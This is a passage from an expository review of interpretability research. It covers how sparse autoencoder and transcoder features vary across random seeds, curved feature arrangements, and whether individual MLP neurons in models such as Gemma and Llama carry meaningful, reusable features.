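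To see whether real entries were combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. The second autoencoder described each direction with about four of its own 2,304 entries. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E, among others. These descriptions explained 55% of the variance in the directions, leaving 45% unexplained. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is sensible, but it means the level of detail is partly the researcher's choice.

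### Features that need more than one direction

Some features, like the circle of weekdays, don't fit on a line. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found other curved arrangements in Llama 3.1 8B, including ones for colours, ages and temperatures. When they moved the activations gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the curve affects what the model does.

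A dictionary can describe such a curve in many ways. Suppose a model arranges hues in a circle, with every hue equally common. Dictionary entries can't have negative activity, so the dictionary needs at least three directions to reach the whole circle. Three directions 120 degrees apart are enough, with at most two active at once. Turning all three by 10 degrees gives a different dictionary that is exactly as accurate and as sparse. Nothing in the activations favours one rotation over another, but all the rotated dictionaries span the same plane, the one that contains the circle. A larger dictionary could instead cover the circle with many entries, each for a small range of hues.

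Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the disagreement between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other twenty lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the eighty almost every time, but the entries for the twenty reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs. We would expect this from the spark condition, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so one entry can often be replaced by a mixture of two others.

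The unstable entries from GPT-2 behaved somewhat similarly. The main directions of variation among the unstable entries in one run also described those in other runs well, which supports the idea that different runs divide up the same space differently. But this space is nothing like a single circle, since its effective dimension was about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that shared subspaces explain every unstable entry.

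So for a feature like hue, it may be arbitrary to say that a particular direction represents it, but not to say that a plane does. Bhalla and colleagues search for groups of entries that tend to be active together or to exclude one another, and interpret each group as a unit.

### Making dictionaries agree

Song and colleagues argue that researchers have given up on consistency too early. To measure it, they match the entries of two dictionaries one to one and average the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. With suitable training, autoencoders on language model activations scored about 0.80. This is an improvement, but it doesn't mean the dictionaries are nearly the same. The average would also be about 0.80 if 70% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.97 and the rest had 0.40.

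Changing the training method can make the entries more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues list several approaches, including tying entries to examples in the data, training on text that the model itself generated, and ordering the entries so that the first few must already give a rough reconstruction. They also compared common kinds of autoencoder on GPT-2:

| Autoencoder | Average active entries | Variance explained | Unstable entries | Stable entries |
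|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activity | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Keeps the 64 most active entries (TopK) | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Learned threshold for each entry (JumpReLU) | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The penalty makes the entries much more stable but worsens the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this trade-off by pooling the entries from many runs, removing near-duplicates, and building a new dictionary from those that recurred most often, which they then trained briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. This method takes several training runs, but it lets researchers keep the entries that don't depend on one seed.

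Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the directions are right. Autoencoders with the penalty were more stable than TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, but in Song and colleagues' artificial test they recovered the true directions much less well (0.63 against 0.97). Every run could also combine colour and shape in the same way because the penalty rewards it. Researchers can also produce agreement by starting every autoencoder from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the autoencoders in its Gemma Scope collection started from one seed, which may have inflated the matches between layers that earlier work reported for their entries.

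### Back to the neurons

Researchers can avoid choosing a dictionary by using the neurons that the network already has. They had mostly abandoned neurons because so many are polysemantic, but Arora and colleagues found that around 100 MLP neurons were enough to control verb agreement, and that neurons explained it about as compactly as autoencoder entries did. Using neurons also avoids the reconstruction error that a dictionary-based explanation has to account for.

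The method also works outside grammar. Arora and colleagues used it to trace how Llama 3.1 8B answers two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons carried the step from the city to its state, and changing their activity changed the answer.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, then asked how much transcoders add to the neurons. A transcoder unit reads along one direction and writes along another, so they could compare both with the directions of each MLP neuron. The comparison is slightly harder for neurons in current models, because each multiplies two readings of the residual stream, *g* and *u*, after passing *g* through a nonlinear function. When the activity is high, the result is close to *gu*, which equals ¼[(*g* + *u*)² − (*g* − *u*)²]. A strongly positive activation therefore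 mostly reflects *g* + *u*, and a strongly negative one mostly reflects *g* − *u*. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the two signs as separate features, each with its own reading direction.

In 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, many units closely matched a single neuron in both directions. These were a minority of the units, but they were active so often that they typically accounted for about half of all activity in late layers.

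They also trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the transcoder's seed:

| Transcoder units | Units that recur with the other seed | Of these, units that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 (74%) |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 (67%) |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

About nine in ten of the units that match neurons recur across two random starts, whatever the size of the transcoder. Among the other units, only about 9% recur in the smallest transcoder and 1% in the largest. The recurrence of the neuron-matching units is strong evidence that they reflect something in Gemma. But it doesn't show that only neurons are real, because slightly over half of the recurring units in the largest transcoder match no neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski mention many more such units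 in transcoders with learned thresholds, which they didn't study closely.

Another test compared how the transcoder and the original layer respond to small changes in their input, with a score of 1 meaning that the responses are proportional. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3, and the units that match neurons scored about the same when tested alone. The remaining units scored about 0.05. So nearly all of the transcoder's resemblance to the layer's local behaviour came from the units that match neurons, although even the full transcoder resembled it only weakly.

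The other units vary partly because their directions still depend on the transcoder's random starting weights. In transcoders that keep only the most active units, the units that match neurons had turned completely away from their starting directions. The others had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with theirs, which is very high for a space with thousands of dimensions.

### Where transcoders still do better

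Transcoder units are better than neurons at picking out very specific features, such as pairs of words. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and looked for the neuron and the transcoder unit that best detected each. The neurons carried information about the phrases, since their activity separated text with the phrase from text without it with an average score of 0.988 out of 1. But they weren't specific to the phrases. In the text that activated each one most, the neuron was almost never responding to the phrase, while the transcoder unit was responding to it 76% of the time.

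A transcoder can also separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it uses three polysemantic neurons in layer 22. The transcoder has units that combine two to four neurons and respond specifically to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can untangle real polysemanticity, but are unsure how far the model itself represents such features. Neurons are easiest to interpret when they are most active, and their weaker activations often cover several topics.

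But better reconstruction doesn't always mean a better account of the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear map to correct their combined output. The resulting model matched the original's predictions more closely than a model built from transcoders did, even though the transcoders reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. Some of what the transcoders reconstructed evidently made little difference to the predictions.

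### Do the same neurons do the same job each time?

A network's neurons are fixed, but researchers still have to decide which of them are responsible for a behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five language models. For each example, they selected the 10% of MLP neurons with the greatest estimated influence on the answer. Only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example were also selected for at least half of the task's examples.

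This result may still be compatible with the small, reusable groups that Arora and colleagues found, because the selections were very large. Ten percent of the neurons in these models is between 23,000 and 35,000, so a core of 200 neurons could appear every time and still make up less than 1% of each selection. Removing the recurring neurons generally hurt the task much more than removing random neurons, and more than removing the neurons for another task. Whole attention heads and MLP layers, by contrast, recurred in most examples but served many tasks.

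More worryingly, two standard ways of estimating influence identified different neurons for the same task, with only 16% of the combined neurons appearing on both lists. The results can therefore depend on the researcher's choice of method even when there is no dictionary to train. The remedy is to test each group by intervention, as Shilov and colleagues did. In their tests, the real groups passed on about 10% of new prompts, compared with only 3% for shuffled groups. Most of the real groups handle common phrases or make particular words less likely, so it is still unclear how much abstract reasoning depends on small groups of neurons.

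In some cases, though, different methods lead to the same neurons. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a 2026 study that both Shilov's and Shabalin's teams build on, traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, which also help the model work out hours, months and weekdays. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder units that match these neurons, and removing those units' contributions lowered addition accuracy from 94% to 31%. This agreement is much better evidence than a label from any one method.

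### Late layers, early layers and the residual stream

The case for neurons is strongest in the later MLP layers. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, even the smallest transcoder had a match for 78% of the neurons, and those with 256,000 units or more matched 93%. Suppose a late-layer neuron responds to Anna's face and passes causal tests. There is little reason to call it an arbitrary description, even if retraining Gemma would have produced a different neuron, because it is part of the network and transcoders repeatedly find such neurons.

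In early layers, few transcoder units match neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, but the training method also matters. When they started a transcoder in layer 22 from the neurons' directions, the share of units whose reading direction resembled a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%, with little loss of accuracy. The lack of a match is therefore poor evidence that the neurons are unimportant. Shilov and colleagues found a group of nine neurons in the first seven layers that detects the plural ending "-s", and a group of eight in the first two layers that detects the adverb ending "-ly". There is good reason to think these neurons represent something, but this doesn't show that early neurons in general do.

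The residual stream has no neurons, so the claim that a direction there belongs to the network needs other support. A useful first test is whether the direction recurs when autoencoders are trained from different random seeds. In GPT-2, more dictionary entries pass this test in later layers. For hues or days of the week, the plane or curve they lie on is a better candidate than any single direction in it. The directions that the next MLP layer's neurons read are also candidates, and finding them requires no dictionary.

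Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose choosing a basis from both a layer's activations and how the output responds to them. Their method ignores directions that never vary in the data or have no effect on the output. In the original album network, it would keep only the direction for the score. That direction doesn't depend on an autoencoder's seed, but it isn't a direction for Anna.
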